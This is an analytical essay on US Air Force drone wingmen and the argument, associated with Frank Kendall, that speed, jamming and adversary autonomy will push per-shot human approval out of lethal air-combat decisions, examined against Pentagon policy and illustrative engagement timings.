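# The argument that enemy autonomy and jamming will force humans out of uncrewed air combat decisions

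## What is a drone wingman, and who decides when it fires?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is building to fight alongside its crewed fighters, directed by a pilot in one of them. The press mostly calls it a drone wingman, after the pilot who flies beside a formation's leader. It will carry missiles, so someone has to decide who gives the order to fire them. Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, is the best known of several people who think that eventually no person will give that order, or at least not for each shot, because enemy machines will react too fast and enemy jamming will cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Judging that view requires knowing how such an aircraft attacks a target and what US policy already lets a weapon do alone.

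### The aircraft and its pilot

The Congressional Research Service briefing paper *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists several jobs the Air Force has in mind for these jets: air-to-air combat, strikes on the ground, reconnaissance, finding targets for others, and electronic warfare, which means disrupting or deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. Officials have put the price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. The Air Force hopes to buy many of them, and in 2023 one of its officials described a notional fleet of 1,000, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. The main reason for wanting so many is China's long-range missiles and air defences. More aircraft would bring more sensors and missiles and give the enemy a more confusing picture, with fewer pilots at risk.

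Two designs are now in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The Air Force wants them in service around the end of the decade and at least 500 in its inventory by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). It is buying the software that flies them under separate contracts with Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, describes this as "software sold separately" and stresses how easily engineers can update it. What the drone does alone and what it leaves to a pilot therefore depend mostly on code and orders, which the Air Force could change without modifying the airframe.

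Onboard software flies the drone, and the pilot in the fighter gives it tasks such as "search that patch of sky" or "stay ahead of me", so far mostly by touching a tablet. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes an October 2025 flight in which an F-22 pilot commanded an older combat drone this way over a Nevada test range. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a similar flight a year later, in which an F-22 pilot gave a prototype of the Fury what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". Nobody has settled how many drones one pilot will handle. Trevithick mentions proposals ranging from three to eight per fighter.

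### From a radar echo to a hit

Suppose a CCA flying ahead of an F-22 detects an unknown aircraft 80 km away with its radar. Nobody can see a jet at that distance, and air forces call fighting at such ranges, with radar and long-range missiles, "beyond visual range". Several things have to happen before a missile shoots the unknown aircraft down.

The drone has to *detect* the other aircraft. Its radar sends out a pulse, and about half a millisecond later a faint echo comes back. The drone can work out the aircraft's distance and direction from the echo, but not whose aircraft it is.

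Then the drone has to *track* the aircraft. Software joins successive echoes into one path and predicts where the aircraft will be next. A missile needs a steady track to guide it to the target.

Identifying the contact is harder. The drone can send a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft with working equipment answers automatically. If no answer comes, the contact could be an enemy fighter, an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the device that sends the answer). Other clues include where the aircraft took off, how it is flying, and what kind of radar it is using.

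Someone or something then has to *decide* whether the aircraft is a lawful target, whether the rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom force may be used) permit an attack, and whether the attack is worth a missile.

To *fire*, the drone gets into position, loads the target's predicted path into the missile and releases it.

Last, the drone has to *guide* the missile, because the target keeps moving. A jet at airliner speed covers about 15 km in a minute. The drone radios corrections to the missile in flight until the missile is close enough to switch on its own small radar and finish the attack alone.

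The argument over drone wingmen is about three of the ways people can take part in this sequence. Under per-shot approval, or "human in the loop", a person must approve each weapon release against each target. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the drone may fire unless a person who is watching stops it. With a "human out of the loop", no person takes part once the drone has left on its mission. The table shows the pilot's part, if any, at each step of the example.

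| Step | Per-shot approval | Human supervision | No human after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Track | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Identify | Drone suggests, pilot confirms | Drone; pilot can correct it | Drone |
| Decide | Pilot | Drone, unless the pilot says no in time | Drone, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Fire | Drone, on the pilot's order | Drone | Drone |
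| Guide | Drone, then the missile alone | Drone, then the missile alone | Drone, then the missile alone |

Machines do the detecting, tracking and guiding in every column, and it would be odd to want a person to do those jobs. The columns differ mainly in the "identify" and "decide" rows.

Per-shot approval and supervision differ in practice when the pilot does nothing. If the F-22 pilot is busy dodging a missile and never looks at the tablet, the drone holds its fire under per-shot approval but shoots down the unknown aircraft under supervision. A dead radio link has the same effect. Per-shot approval can therefore miss a target, while supervision can destroy the wrong aircraft if the drone has misidentified it.

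Per-shot approval also gives less assurance than it seems to, because the pilot can't see the contact either. The tablet shows a symbol that the drone's software has already sorted, perhaps with a label such as "probably hostile", and a pilot with no other information may have little to go on except the label. Even at the "no human after launch" end of the table, a commander has chosen the area, the hours and the kinds of aircraft the drone may attack, which military planners would call prior authorization.

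### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the American military's rules for these weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023, and another revision was pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in 2026. The article's criticism that people use the various terms for these weapons interchangeably is fair, since the official definitions are narrower than everyday usage.

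The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who picks the target, regardless of how clever the machine is.

If the F-22 pilot selects the contact at 80 km as the target, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if its software found the contact, tracked it, suggested it, chose when to fire and steered the missile. If the contact turns out to be four aircraft in formation and the pilot selects the formation, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" counts as a specific target group. The drone could then fire four missiles on one human choice, which is looser than per-shot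 approval. But if the pilot tells the drone to attack any fighter of a certain model that it comes across, the weapon becomes autonomous, because a model of aircraft is a class, not a specific target group.

This definition also covers drones under human supervision, because the Pentagon treats "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override, as one kind of autonomous weapon. So two of the three columns in the table describe autonomous weapons, a term that tends to alarm people, and in one of them a person watches the whole time.

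The general standard requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does. Because the standard applies to autonomous weapons, a weapon that selects its own targets must be able to meet it. It covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come from someone far from the cockpit and well before the shot. The word "appropriate" also sets no fixed amount of judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that says there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The primer explains that human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather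 than manual control of it.

A commander exercises judgment in this sense by sending a CCA for one hour into airspace where only enemy aircraft are flying, with orders to attack fighters. The word "appropriate" leaves open whether that is enough judgment.

Pentagon policy does restrict autonomous weapons. They must keep engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Most also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before the military fields them. This includes weapons with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, so the Air Force could not avoid the review by building a CCA that can switch between the two. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

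These rules are a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, so the policy does not ban them. The original version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), set the same standard of human judgment and required a similar senior review. Its closest thing to a per-shot rule was a provision about semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose contact with their operators. Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) states that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for the decision to use lethal force.

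The Air Force has nonetheless promised that a human will decide when its drone wingmen fire. In July 2026, after a Fury prototype fired a missile at a simulated target, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stated that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. The general in charge of the programme added that the drone can run the firing sequence itself "within pilot-defined parameters". Together, these statements describe a semi-autonomous weapon and, on a strict reading, human approval of each shot. The Air Force chose this policy for this aircraft without being required to by the directive.

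### Older weapons that fire or finish alone

Weapons that fire without approval for each shot are decades old. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, the radar and missile system on many US Navy warships, both entered service in the 1980s. Breaking Defense notes that both have fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to answer in time. A human crew supervises the system and can turn the mode on or off, but while it is on, the system can launch interceptors without a person choosing each target.

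The Pentagon's original 2012 directive exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they do not select humans as targets. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones. On the face of it, a CCA that shot down a missile coming straight at it, with a pilot able to step in, would not need senior review, but one that searched for enemy fighters and chose which to attack would.

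Patriot and Aegis are good evidence that the American military accepts machine firing in some conditions, but weaker evidence about drone wingmen. Both mostly protect a known place against things flying toward it, with a crew at the controls. An inbound ballistic missile is also hard to mistake for an airliner, whereas a drone wingman might face an unknown aircraft 80 km away that may not be approaching anyone.

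The radar-guided missile is a closer comparison, because a drone wingman will carry one. The AIM-120, the type that the Fury prototype fired, has been in American service since 1991. In the last part of its flight, it homes in with its own radar, without help from the aircraft that launched it. The Pentagon counts "fire and forget" missiles like this as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that, when the missile's radar switches on, the only aircraft in the space it searches are the ones an operator selected. The missile cannot guarantee this itself, and it may home in on an airliner that has strayed into that space.

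So a person chooses the target, and a machine finds it again at the end. Pilots have accepted this for decades, partly because the machine searches for only a few seconds, in a patch of sky that someone chose shortly before. A CCA with the same freedom could search for an hour or more.

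## What exactly do Kendall and others claim?

Since 2023, Kendall has said in interviews, speeches and a book that the Air Force will eventually have to let its drone wingmen search and fire without a person approving each shot. The short quotes people repeat are blunter than his full positions, and his reasons have shifted a little.

### Kendall's statements, 2023 to 2026

Kendall has a West Point degree, was vice president of engineering at the missile maker Raytheon, and has done unpaid work as a human rights lawyer, according to CMIST's *Lethal Autonomy* (2026), the notice for an October 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon University. As Air Force Secretary, he led the department that was buying the drone wingmen, so he had a stake in the argument as well as expert knowledge.

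The earliest of these statements appeared in Lipton (2023), *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits*, which The New York Times published on 21 November 2023. Lipton reported that Air Force generals expected to require human approval before lethal action, at least at first. Kendall told him that the machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own, while people kept oversight of how the military deployed them. "Individual decisions versus not doing individual decisions is the difference between winning and losing," he said. "Individual decisions" is probably his most exact description of what he would give up, which is a separate human decision for each shot. He also doubted that opponents would accept such a limit, and thought that the United States would give them a huge advantage by accepting it alone.

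Eleven days later, on 2 December, Kendall spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, members of Congress and defence executives. His best-known line comes from this session, and the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* quotes it in context: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." His reason was that AI would do complicated things more accurately than people and much faster, with speed the key difference. In a remark that gets less attention, he added that people could still supervise the AI and watch what it was doing, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose".

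Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* reports more of the session. Kendall dismissed the idea of a "rogue robot" that shoots everything in sight. He named two mistakes an armed machine could make: failing to attack a target it should have, and attacking civilians or friendly forces. He wanted clearer rules about which people answer for such mistakes, because "you don't enforce laws against machines". He also said that the AI of the day was nowhere near general human intelligence and worked best at recognising patterns and sifting intelligence data. His line about losing was therefore a forecast about machines he did not think existed yet.

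In July 2024, at a British air show, Kendall spent much of an interview with Breaking Defense on who is responsible if a drone breaks the laws of war: the person who used it, the designer, the tester, or someone in the chain of command. He had no answer yet. He did say that American policy was to have "meaningful human control of the application of force" and that "we're gonna keep that". This is stronger than the wording in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lipton had reported that American diplomats at the United Nations kept objecting to "meaningful human control", the phrase Kendall used, and preferred "within a responsible human chain of command".

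He then conceded that the phrase leaves a lot of "gray space". A promise of human control doesn't settle how certain a pilot or drone facing the unknown aircraft at 80 km must be, before firing, that it is a threat and that the shot won't kill civilians. He expected adversaries to worry much less about these questions, and to relax their limits further as a fight got harder.

### The book

Kendall's *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It Or Not* came out on 7 July 2026. Breaking Defense's extract from it, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (Kendall, 2026), is mostly about arms control. He says he supports arms control where a treaty can be enforced, but argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons can't be.

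He first argues that a ban needs a line between permitted and forbidden weapons, and he can't find one. A line between defensive and offensive weapons fails because an autonomous air defence system can shoot down an airliner. A line at some degree of autonomy fails because software for finding targets, guessing an enemy's intentions and planning an attack improves gradually, with no natural place to stop. Banning weapons on all uncrewed vehicles would outlaw drones that armies already use, and probably cruise missiles too, but still let crewed aircraft fire autonomously.

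He says there is one sharp boundary, between preparing to fire and firing. But in a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, usually digital, and a human decision reaches it over a data link. To cheat, a country would only have to build in a way for the machine to close the switch itself. Inspectors could catch this only with very detailed design information and very intrusive access, which no government would grant.

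This is a good argument against relying on inspections but a weaker one against having any rule. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief negotiator on the issue, told Lipton that we should not do without laws against murder just because people still commit it. Kendall could fairly reply that a murderer does not usually gain a decisive advantage over everyone who obeys the law, whereas he fears a cheating air force would. That reply depends on how big the advantage is, and the extract includes no measurements, only the assertion that the advantages "will become increasingly apparent."

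Kendall wants to hold people responsible for autonomous weapons rather than ban them. Everyone who designs, tests, buys, fields, operates or politically authorises such a weapon would have a legal duty to make sure it complies with the law of armed conflict. He suggests strict liability in some cases, so that a person could be liable without intending harm or being careless. He also suggests that a designated official certify each weapon, much as regulators certify that an aircraft is fit to fly. He would keep the law's current standard for collateral damage as a minimum, and he asks whether machines that decide on lethal attacks should have to meet a higher one.

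He also thinks autonomy allows tactics that no commander would order with people aboard, such as deliberately sacrificing cheap vehicles to draw fire and expose the enemy. That is a reason to use drones, but not a reason to let them fire without permission, because a drone waiting for permission can draw fire just as well.

Nine days after publication, Kendall joined an online discussion, the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026). The institute is a think tank on air power. According to Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*, he said that once AI does a better job than a person of deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". He added: "But you got to be confident of that." He wanted thorough testing, and he wanted the machine to start out better than a person at their best, since it would never be tired or afraid. His example was a soldier on a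 rifle range deciding which pop-up targets to shoot, a task at which he could easily imagine AI being perfect. (He also described a flight in an F-16 that AI was flying, which impressed him, but that was about handling an aircraft.)

Kendall's argument at the Mitchell Institute differs somewhat from the one he made at the Reagan Forum in 2023. The 2023 argument was mainly about speed. Taken alone, it would push an air force to give up per-shot approval even if its machines chose targets worse than its pilots do, as long as the machines were fast enough to win. The Mitchell argument is about judgment, and it allows the change only where the machine is at least as good as the person. The two arguments agree if the machines turn out to be both faster and better. But if China fielded fast, careless machines in 2030 and American ones had not yet passed Kendall's tests, his speed argument would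 favor switching while his testing condition would require waiting. I don't see anything in his published remarks that settles which should take priority.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers have been friendly to the book, at least in the passages its publishers chose to reproduce. Post Hill Press quotes a review in The Dispatch by Joseph Chapa, who has written on the ethics of drone warfare. Chapa accepts that AI offers faster decisions and less risk to the people who operate weapons, and he thinks Kendall is as qualified as anyone to advise the Pentagon. But he writes that statistical AI systems have already had unintended consequences in civilian life, and that the same kinds of error could have grave consequences in war. Kendall lists such errors himself, so the two probably disagree about how well testing and legal liability can control them.

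A second review, *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, is excerpted on Permuted Press' *Lethal Autonomy* page. The reviewer praises Kendall's book but notes that some technologies that were supposed to transform war did so, while others disappointed their advocates. The reviewer thinks that whether a technology works is rarely the most important question, and that strategy should come before any reorganisation of the armed forces. A drone wingman could decide as fast as Kendall expects and still make little difference to a war whose outcome depends on something else, such as which side runs out of missiles. The publisher's description of the book, by contrast, claims that autonomous weapons will make current militaries "almost entirely obsolete".

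### Who said it before, and since

The idea is much older than the drone wingman. Thomas Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, made a version of it in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). The article appeared in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, which published it again in 2011. According to a news story copied to a pilots' forum, Adams argued that new weapons would be so fast, small and numerous that people could not direct the battle. He thought that weapons then in development would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". In 2026 the Air Force still promises that a person will decide when its drone wingmen fire, so the decline has been slower than he suggested, at least for this kind of weapon.

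Adams argued that battle would become too fast for people to keep up. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Defense Secretary, added a warning that the United States might face a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. Two years later the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* used the name "hyperwar" for fighting at speeds that people cannot fully anticipate, and argued that AI could upset the rule that the larger force usually wins. When Kendall spoke in 2023, he added only the prediction of defeat and his authority as the person buying the aircraft.

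Others have since made the case. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) separate "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it". They think moral objections should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions, partly because such objections have rarely stopped a weapon. Thomas Hammes, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, told Lipton that democracies have a "moral imperative" to build autonomous weapons, since many people would die if they lost a major war.

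The retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan added jamming to the argument in March 2026. They wrote in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it* that electronic warfare in Ukraine was cutting the links between operators and their machines, and that the side that waits for human approval "will lose". In the remarks above, Kendall argues from speed and from what adversaries will do, not from jamming. The point in the 2023 article that autonomous drones can often keep going when communications fail was Lipton's.

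### A weak claim and a strong one

These writers make similar claims about losing, but they disagree about how much human control must be given up. The weak claim is that a force that needs a person's approval for every shot will lose to one that doesn't. Someone who accepts this can still want a pilot to supervise the drones, or a commander to limit the area, hours and kinds of target beforehand. The strong claim is that people, including supervisors, must leave the decision altogether once fighting starts.

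James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the strong claim in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He predicts that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose, because the side that slows down to let a person step in will be destroyed while it waits. He is imagining AI that matches people at every mental task and directs millions of drones, which is very different from an F-22 pilot with a few CCAs. Lacey still wants people to decide whether to start a war. He expects staff officers to write down the commander's intentions in advance, perhaps over tens of thousands of pages, and AI agents to overrule other AI agents after that.

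Kendall holds the weak claim, but one of his sentences fits it awkwardly. If people may supervise but will lose whenever they intervene, it is unclear what the supervision is for. Suppose an F-22 pilot sees that one of her drones is about to fire at a contact she has good reason to think is an airliner. Kendall would presumably want her to stop it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window by law for autonomous lethal attacks. If Kendall is right about speed, a window long enough to help the pilot could also be long enough for her side to lose the fight.

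Kendall probably objects to people second-guessing each shot in the middle of a fight, but accepts that they can call a drone off, move it or tighten its orders. His words to Lipton about oversight of deployment fit this reading. So does his remark at the Mitchell Institute, reported by Air Force Times, that he wanted simulations to check whether operators' interventions were necessary. He would have no reason to check this if he thought they never were.

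### The argument as numbered premises

Nobody quoted here lays the argument out in full. Put together from Kendall and the others, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can decide to fire faster than people can, by enough to matter in an air fight.
2. Enemy jamming will often cut the link between drone and pilot, so that no approval can arrive.
3. Adversaries will let their machines fire without per-shot approval.
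4. The resulting advantage will decide battles.
5. So a force that means to win must drop per-shot approval.

Speed and jamming support the conclusion separately. The pilot may be too slow even if the link works perfectly, and the link may be jammed even if the fight is slow, so anyone defending per-shot approval has to answer both points. Faster firing could help an air force even against an opponent that kept its own people in the loop. The premise about adversaries is needed to show that the Air Force can't safely forgo that advantage, because the opponent will have taken its people out.

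The list has no premise about mistakes, but a drone that shoots down friendly fighters is also losing the battle. Kendall addresses this with his condition that people must be confident in the machine, but those who repeat his line about losing often leave that condition out.

An air force could test the premise about speed by simulating the same fight many times and changing only the delay before the drone may fire, from none to five seconds to thirty. If losses hardly change until the delay is very long, the machines' greater speed doesn't matter much. A close-range dogfight would be a poor test, because drone wingmen are likely to fire many of their missiles from beyond visual range.

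Measuring the effect of jamming requires flight tests of the actual link against realistic jammers, at the distances where a fighter and its drones would operate. The length of the dropouts matters as much as their number, since a pilot can probably tolerate a two-second dropout but can't do much about a ten-minute one. Ukraine's experience comes largely from small drones with operators on the ground, so it is only suggestive for jets.

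The claim about what adversaries will do is the hardest to test. Purchases, exercises and military writings can show that a country is able to let its machines fire without human approval, but they can't easily show that it will. Kendall argues that a ban can't be verified because inspectors can't tell how the switch is set. If he is right, intelligence analysts can't tell either, which makes this premise very hard to check before a war. Kendall also expects adversaries to loosen their limits under pressure, so even good evidence of restraint in peacetime wouldn't reassure him. A planner might reasonably prepare for the worst anyway, but that precaution doesn't establish what China will do.

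Testing the claim that the advantage of firing without human approval decides battles would require large exercises or war games in which one side still requires approval for each shot and the sides are otherwise equal. The losses counted must include aircraft that each side shoots down by mistake. If the result depends mainly on who has more missiles or the better radar, the approval rule is a minor handicap.

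Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest. A drone that fires without approval for each shot is not necessarily an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because a pilot can select a whole formation as one target.

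## How much time does an air fight leave for a human decision?

Kendall's argument about speed holds only if air fights are so fast that the seconds a person takes to approve a shot decide who wins. That is true of some fights but not others. Two jets that detect each other at long range take minutes to meet, but a chance to fire in a close turning fight can last only a second or two, and an incoming missile may leave ten seconds for the entire response. Governments keep real missile ranges and radar performance mostly secret, but round numbers are good enough to illustrate the effect of a delay.

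### Beyond visual range

Suppose the unknown aircraft at 80 km and the drone are flying straight at each other, each at 300 m/s, about the speed of sound at high altitude. They close at 600 m/s and would meet in 133 seconds. Aviation Week's *Air-to-Air Missiles Gain Range, Sophistication To Counter New Threats* reports that pilots face closing speeds of up to 20 miles a minute, or about 540 m/s, which leave little time to react.

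A pilot who takes 10 seconds to approve a shot lets the aircraft come 6 km closer, which is 7.5% of the initial 80 km. Often the pilot can decide before the drone is able to fire. If the drone's missile is useful out to 60 km, the drone has to fly for another 33 seconds to get within range, and the pilot can use all of that time to think. The approval time matters only once the aircraft is within range, and how much it matters depends on what the enemy does in those 10 seconds.

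Suppose the enemy jet carries an identical missile that averages 1 km/s, and its software fires at 60 km with no person involved, while the drone waits for its pilot to decide. If both aircraft keep flying straight, the enemy's missile and the drone approach each other at 1.3 km/s, and the missile hits after 46 seconds. By then the drone's own missile is also in flight.

| Time the pilot takes to approve | Distance between the aircraft when the drone fires | Distance from the drone's missile to the enemy when the enemy's missile hits the drone |
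|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 59 km | 1.4 km |
| 10 seconds | 54 km | 7 km |
| 30 seconds | 42 km | 21 km |

Each second of delay leaves the drone's missile 0.7 km farther from its target when the drone is shot down. The drone has to radio corrections to the missile until the missile turns on its own radar, say 15 km from the target. With a 10-second approval, the missile is already inside that distance when the drone is lost, so it probably hits and each side loses an aircraft, as would have happened with no delay. With a 30-second approval, the missile still needs corrections when the drone is lost, and the enemy probably survives. On these numbers, delay starts to matter at about 21 seconds.

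The calculation makes per-shot approval look somewhat better than it is, because real pilots don't fly straight. They fire and then turn away so that the enemy's missile runs out of speed. The side that comes under fire first has to turn first, perhaps too early to keep guiding its own missile. Stealth also shortens the fight. If the drone can't detect the enemy until 30 km, the two would meet in 50 seconds, and a 10-second approval would use up a fifth of the distance. The enemy may well have seen the drone and fired already. In that case the drone's main problem is that it detected the enemy late, and removing the pilot's approval would recover only part of the lost time.

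*Aircraft Evaluation Using Stochastic Duels* (Gay, 2017), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, comes close to testing how much time matters. It uses a probability model of a one-on-one fight between a Eurofighter and a Russian Su-30. The aircraft first race to detect and fire at long range, and any that survive go on to a dogfight. Gay varied the inputs to see which ones changed the winner. In the long-range part, the time to detect and fire had a significant effect, as did the missile's chance of a kill and the aircraft's speed. For the whole duel, his list of the most influential factors contains the missile, the aircraft's speed in both parts and how hard it can turn, but not the time to detect and fire. This suggests that seconds matter at long range but don't dominate the result. However, the model treats detection and firing as a single step, so it can't show how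 much of the delay is due to the pilot.

History suggests that most crews who lost air fights had no decision to make, because they didn't know they were under attack. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, cites a US Air Force analysis of 112 engagements in Vietnam, which found that 80% of the crews who lost their aircraft hadn't known an attack was coming. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90% of his victims suspected nothing. An unnoticed attacker can usually spare ten seconds for a human decision, and the ability to fire faster wouldn't help a victim who hasn't noticed the attack. These cases are a strong reason to have machines watch for attackers, but a much weaker reason to let them fire without human approval.

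The Vietnam figures come from an era of bad long-range missiles, so they are a rough guide to a fight in 2030. The radar-guided Sparrow brought down its target 8% of the time between 1965 and 1968, compared with 71% in pre-war tests. But identification also slowed long-range fights in that period. According to CSBA, crews had trouble using the full range of their radar missiles because they had to be sure that a contact was hostile before launching, and the friend-or-foe equipment of the 1960s was too unreliable to confirm it. If identification is still the slow step, an air force that automates the firing decision without improving identification will either save little time or shoot at contacts it hasn't identified.

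### Close turning combat

Kendall's argument is most plausible in a dogfight. CSBA explains that to hit with a gun, an attacker has to be in the same plane of motion as the target, within range, and aiming ahead of it, sometimes by 100 m or more in the Korean and Vietnam wars. A jet at 550 miles per hour covers about 250 m every second, so these conditions may all hold for only a second or two. A pilot in another aircraft who needs five seconds to read a request and press a button will approve the shot too late. Even a one-second delay could use up half the opportunity. Modern heat-seeking missiles need less careful aim, which allows more time, but probably not enough for a request and reply.

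Close-range air fights are now uncommon. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 88% of aerial victories since the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to missiles and dates the last gun kill to 1988, in the Iran-Iraq war. The 88% includes short-range missiles, so it overstates the share of kills made beyond visual range. Still, it would be odd for an air force to base the firing rule for all its drones on its rarest kind of fight.

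A pilot can also approve the target before the turning fight starts. Suppose she identifies an enemy fighter at 40 km and tells the drone to attack only that aircraft, with one missile. The two jets meet about 67 seconds later, the drone turns with its opponent, and it fires when the angle is right. Directive 3000.09 allows a drone to choose when to fire at a target a human has selected, and the Air Force's promise about its drone wingmen seems to allow this too.

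Early approval works less well when a second enemy fighter joins, because the pilot hasn't approved it as a target, so the drone must either request approval again or leave it alone. Early approval also depends on the drone keeping track of which aircraft is which as they cross. If the drone loses its target and picks up the nearest jet instead, the pilot's approval doesn't cover that jet.

### An incoming missile

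If a drone detects a missile 10 km away, approaching at 1 km/s, it has 10 seconds before impact. Suppose it carries small interceptors that also fly at 1 km/s. If it fires at once, the first interceptor meets the missile 5 km away after 5 seconds, and if that one misses, a second can meet it at 2.5 km. If the drone waits 5 seconds for approval, the first interceptor meets the missile at 2.5 km and a second can meet it at a little over 1 km, assuming the drone can launch that quickly. If approval takes 10 seconds, the missile hits the drone before it can fire.

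When a drone is under missile attack, waiting for a human to approve each shot at the missile can mean losing the drone. The case for requiring approval is also weakest here, because a missile has nobody on board and is hard to mistake for an airliner. The Pentagon has at least partly accepted this by not requiring senior review for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones. Other defences, such as turning hard, dropping flares or jamming the missile's radar, aren't attacks on anyone and need no approval.

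Shooting at the aircraft that launched the missile can help if that aircraft is still sending guidance, since a pilot under fire may turn away and stop guiding the missile. It does nothing against a missile that has switched to its own radar. The ten-second limit is therefore a much better argument for automatic defence against missiles than for automatic attacks on the people who fire them.

### One pilot and many requests

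Suppose the pilot has four drones instead of one, and each sends two requests at about the same moment. At 5 seconds each, she needs 40 seconds to answer all eight, and in that time the enemy comes 24 km closer. The average request waits 22.5 seconds for an answer, longer than the 21 seconds at which delay began to matter in the long-range example. With eight drones per fighter, the highest ratio that Trevithick mentions, she would need 80 seconds, and the enemy would cover 48 of the original 80 km. She also has to fly her own aircraft and may have to dodge a missile.

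A person can decide about one contact quickly enough for most long-range fights, but probably not about sixteen in turn. I think this queue supports Kendall's view better than human reaction time does.

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the top military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised the same problem on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a yearly conference on military training and simulation. Trevithick reports that Cropsey described a "massive cognitive load" that was already overwhelming operators in real time, and warned that the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all its drones and sensors. Cropsey gave no measurements, and his remark about cognitive load referred to military operators generally. But his office buys the drones, so he has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to use.

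Cropsey would keep a person "responsible for making lethal decisions", and he wants the choices that reach that person to be largely intuitive. He compares a good control system to a phone, which is complicated inside and simple to use. He also wants much faster decisions, with the caveat "speed kills, wear a seatbelt".

Software could shorten the queue without taking over the decision. Several drones will often send requests about the same aircraft, so software can merge them. It can also put the most urgent requests first. If the eight requests concern one formation of four enemy fighters, each seen by two drones, the pilot can select the formation once. A controller on another aircraft could also handle some of the requests, as long as the radio link holds.

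All of these measures reduce the attention that each target gets. A pilot who selects a formation may not notice that its fourth member is a friendly jet on its way home. If decisions are simplified too far, the person is only pressing "yes", and a pilot who approves 16 requests in 80 seconds may already be near that limit. Researchers could find the limit in simulators by planting friendly aircraft among the requests and measuring how often pilots approve attacks on them as the number of drones goes up.

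### What AI pilots have done so far

Tests of AI in the cockpit are often cited as evidence that people are too slow. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) describes one such test, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, finished in 2020. Eight teams built AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The strongest agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts. They practised against copies of themselves, faster than real time. In the final, the winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 weapons instructor in all five rounds.

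Moscioni, who has been a US Navy pilot, thinks accounts of the result underplay two limits. Both sides flew the same type of aircraft, and the instructor wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the g-forces of a real turn. The lack of g-forces should, if anything, have helped the human, since hard turns tire pilots but not software. A more serious omission is that the simulation gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. The trials also did not test target selection, because the only other aircraft was the enemy.

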